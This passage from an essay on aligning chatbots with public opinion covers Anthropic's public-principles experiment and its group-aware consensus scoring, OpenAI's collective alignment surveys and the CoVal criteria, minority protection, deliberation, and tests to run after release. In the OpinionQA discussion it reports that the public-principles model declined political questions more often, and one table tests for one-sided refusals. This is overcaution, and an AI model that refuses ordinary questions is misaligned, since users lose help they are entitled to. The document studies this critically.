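1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
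2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers supplied. After 30 votes they could add their own, and they contributed 1,127.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
4. A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by its support in both.
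5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles. They merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in the fourth step is called *group-aware consensus*. It multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement *s*:

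$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Suppose one group made up two thirds of the participants, and 95 percent of that group and 70 percent of the other agreed with a statement. Overall support would be 87 percent, but the score would be only 0.67, so the statement would be excluded.

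Participants agreed with one another on most of the statements. For the median statement, the gap between the shares that agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. People are far more divided on abortion, though they also agree more easily that a chatbot should be respectful than on what respect requires.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The public's principles shared about half of their ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model was also less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes.

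On OpinionQA, however, the model scored two to three points lower with every political group, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer political questions more often. A roughly representative sample of Americans had asked for an impartial model and got one that scored as less representative. A developer judging the project by that score would call it a failure, even though the model may have been closer to what the participants wanted.

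Nobody knows how much closer, because Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how well such a model follows individual principles. The public's principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those conflicts.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

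The 80 percent figure may exaggerate how well the rules fit public opinion. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so those preferences may have influenced how it applied the rules.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company turned down participants' wishes for tailored political content and for erotica for adults. It had a serious reason to be careful about politics, since someone who judges one answer at a time can't see the danger of mass manipulation. But the participants never saw the final proposals, and the company made the final decisions, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

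In a follow-up on people's reasons, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published *CoVal*, which contains about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants in the same survey, for answers to 986 prompts. The full version includes criteria that conflict with each other. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, both of which participants rated positively on average. The core version omits both but keeps a warning about the legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

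In a test on new answers with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's preferences better than an individual's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment as one of the company's ways of gathering public feedback.

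### Whether public rules can protect a minority

Caputo's objection that the public's principles amount to majority rule is a little unfair to group-aware consensus, because a large group that opposes a statement can keep it out. But a small minority can still be outvoted. Suppose 5 percent of participants belong to a minority, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Even if they all fall into the smaller of the two groups, which has a third of the participants, they make up only 15 percent of it. The score is 1 × 0.85 = 0.85, so the statement easily passes.

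A large group can also veto a rule that would protect someone else. A statement fails if fewer than 72 percent of either group agree with it, so one group can block a protection that divided the participants, such as priority for marginalised communities.

One answer Caputo mentions is to let people set the values of the AI they use. This would help a member of a minority with her own assistant, but not with the one her landlord uses. Another option is a simulated jury. A developer trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge a case, then chooses which kinds of people are on the jury and in what proportions. For a case about religious discrimination, half the seats could go to religious minorities. However, whoever chooses the jury has a lot of influence over the verdict.

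Caputo also describes a University of Washington project that asks people to judge cases instead of principles. Experts identify the details that matter in a real case, such as a person's age. A language model then writes versions of the case that vary those details, and members of the public judge possible answers to each. People who cannot agree on a theory of discrimination may still agree that a landlord should not turn away a particular Muslim couple. The team had not yet trained a model this way when Caputo wrote, and a prejudiced public could still judge the cases badly.

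None of these methods guarantees a minority anything. A developer who wants a guarantee has to place certain rights above the public's principles, as Dworkin places rights above ordinary political decisions, and let the public decide the questions those rights leave open.

### Whether deliberation changes the answers

OpenAI concedes that its participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Anthropic's participants voted on each other's statements rather than discussing them. People might ask for different rules if they had time to learn about the subject and debate it.

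Research on other subjects suggests that they would. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) summarises studies of deliberative forums. As in deliberative polls, participants learned about the subject. They also moved toward more moderate positions and became less hostile to their political opponents. People were more willing to accept an outcome they disliked if they thought the process was fair.

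Neither company's project compared the same people's answers before and after a discussion, so neither shows how much deliberation would change a chatbot's rules. More moderate answers are also not necessarily better. If 70 percent of a population would deny a minority some right, the moderate position might be to grant half of it.

Deliberation is also hard to expand. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, so a 5 percent minority would have five seats in an assembly of 100. Enríquez and colleagues propose using language models to summarise thousands of contributions, but warn that such summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. A developer who used these summaries to correct a skewed model could therefore reintroduce the skew.

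### Five requests

To choose a remedy for each kind of request, a developer can start by asking whether the answer is a fact about a population, whom it affects, whether people can reasonably disagree about it, and whether the system can abstain.

| Request | Fact about a population? | Whom it affects | Reasonable disagreement? | Can the system abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do most Americans think of a universal basic income? | Yes | Mainly the user | Only about survey methods | Yes, but it has no reason to |
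| Should I take my shoes off at my host's house? | Largely | The guest and the host | More between communities than within them | Yes, but that is no help |
| Would a universal basic income help the US economy? | No | The public, if the answers shift opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Should employers be free to reject members of a religious minority? | No | Above all, the minority | Only about special cases | Yes |
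| Which 40 of these 100 families should get a nursery place? | No | All 100 families | Yes | No |

Matching is the right aim for the first request, but the model should describe the distribution of opinion instead of sampling from it. A good answer gives the percentages, the date of the survey and the people it covered. The percentages matter because "most people oppose it" could mean 51 percent or 90 percent, although someone who favours majority matching might be content with that answer. Supporters of deliberation would also want to include what people think after discussing the subject. All of them can agree that the model's own leanings are irrelevant.

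Rudeness depends on what people in the host's community think, so Coyne would look for evidence of their views. The model should follow the majority here. If 80 percent of hosts expect guests to remove their shoes, a model that sampled from the distribution of views would tell one guest in five to keep them on. The user also has to be able to say where the house is, so this question calls for steering by community. Defenders of moral correction would reject a custom that demeans someone, such as serving women last. Others would object that a majority's idea of politeness can differ from that of the people being insulted, since Black raters found texts more offensive than the average rater did.

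The basic income question mixes facts with values. The model can report what trials of the policy have found and then present the range of reasonable positions, an approach called Overton pluralism. The CoVal survey used the same question as a prompt, and the core criteria for it include evidence from trials and a thorough account of the pros and cons. If a user asks for the best case for one side, the model can let the user steer its answer. Defenders of distribution matching might still want to give each position space in proportion to its support. Those who prefer abstention would have the model stop after the evidence, and a utilitarian who was sure the policy does the most good would think a balanced answer misleads people.

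A survey can measure opposition to a religious minority's rights, but it can't show that the opposition is justified. The remedy here is moral correction, in which the developer publishes a principle of equal treatment and adds it to its floor. Reasonable people can still disagree about special cases, such as whether a church may require its priests to share its faith, and the model should present several views on those cases.

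Some evidence suggests that the public might accept such a principle. In the case of the manager who didn't want to hire women, participants on average rated it a fault for the model to help him, even within the law. But they were not a representative sample of any country. Defenders of popular authority would want the public to adopt the principle before it bound anyone. Gabriel would ask the developer to defend it as fair to people of different beliefs, without claiming it is true. Both might end up with the same rule, and would then disagree mainly about who may change it.

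The nursery places are different because the system has to act. Leaving a place empty helps nobody, listing reasonable views doesn't fill it, and an official who is handed the decision faces the same problem. The town that runs the nursery needs a rule before the applications arrive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake negotiate it, including parents who may lose, while Coyne's approach would point to a representative panel with binding authority. In either case, the floor should forbid discrimination.

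Even then, people would disagree about how to turn opinions into a rule. Suppose 70 of the families want to allocate places by waiting time and 30 by need. Majority rule would allocate all 40 places by waiting time, while a proportional rule would allocate 28 by waiting time and 12 by need. Drawing a family's opinion at random for each place would give about the same split on average, but no family could know in advance which standard would apply to it. An expert in child development might want to allocate every place by need, whatever the parents think.

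### Tests after release

A remedy can work in the laboratory and fail with real users, so developers need to keep testing the product. Each remedy has its own characteristic failure:

| Remedy | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Compare the model's estimates with a survey published after its release, for the nation and for each large group | The national figures are right but the group figures are wrong |
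| Majority matching | Ask a new sample of the community to rate the advice, with enough people from its minorities | One group rates it much lower than the others |
| Overton pluralism or balance | Ask people with each view whether real answers, including short ones, represent that view | Approval is much lower among people with one of the views |
| Abstention | Make equivalent political requests from both sides | The model refuses one side more often |
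| Steering | Ask for an assessment of the same argument with and without the user's background | The assessment moves toward the user's opinion |
| Moral correction | Change only the group that a request concerns | The answer changes without a relevant reason |
| Rules from a panel or negotiation | Compare a sample of the system's decisions with the rule | The decisions depart from it |

Tests of systems that allocate something have to measure decisions rather than explanations, because the two can differ, as they did in the study of German loans.

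The tests also need enough cases to find rare failures. Suppose changing an applicant's religion turns an acceptance into a rejection 2 percent of the time. A test of 20 accepted applications would miss the problem about 67 percent of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). With 200 applications, the chance of missing it falls to about 2 percent.
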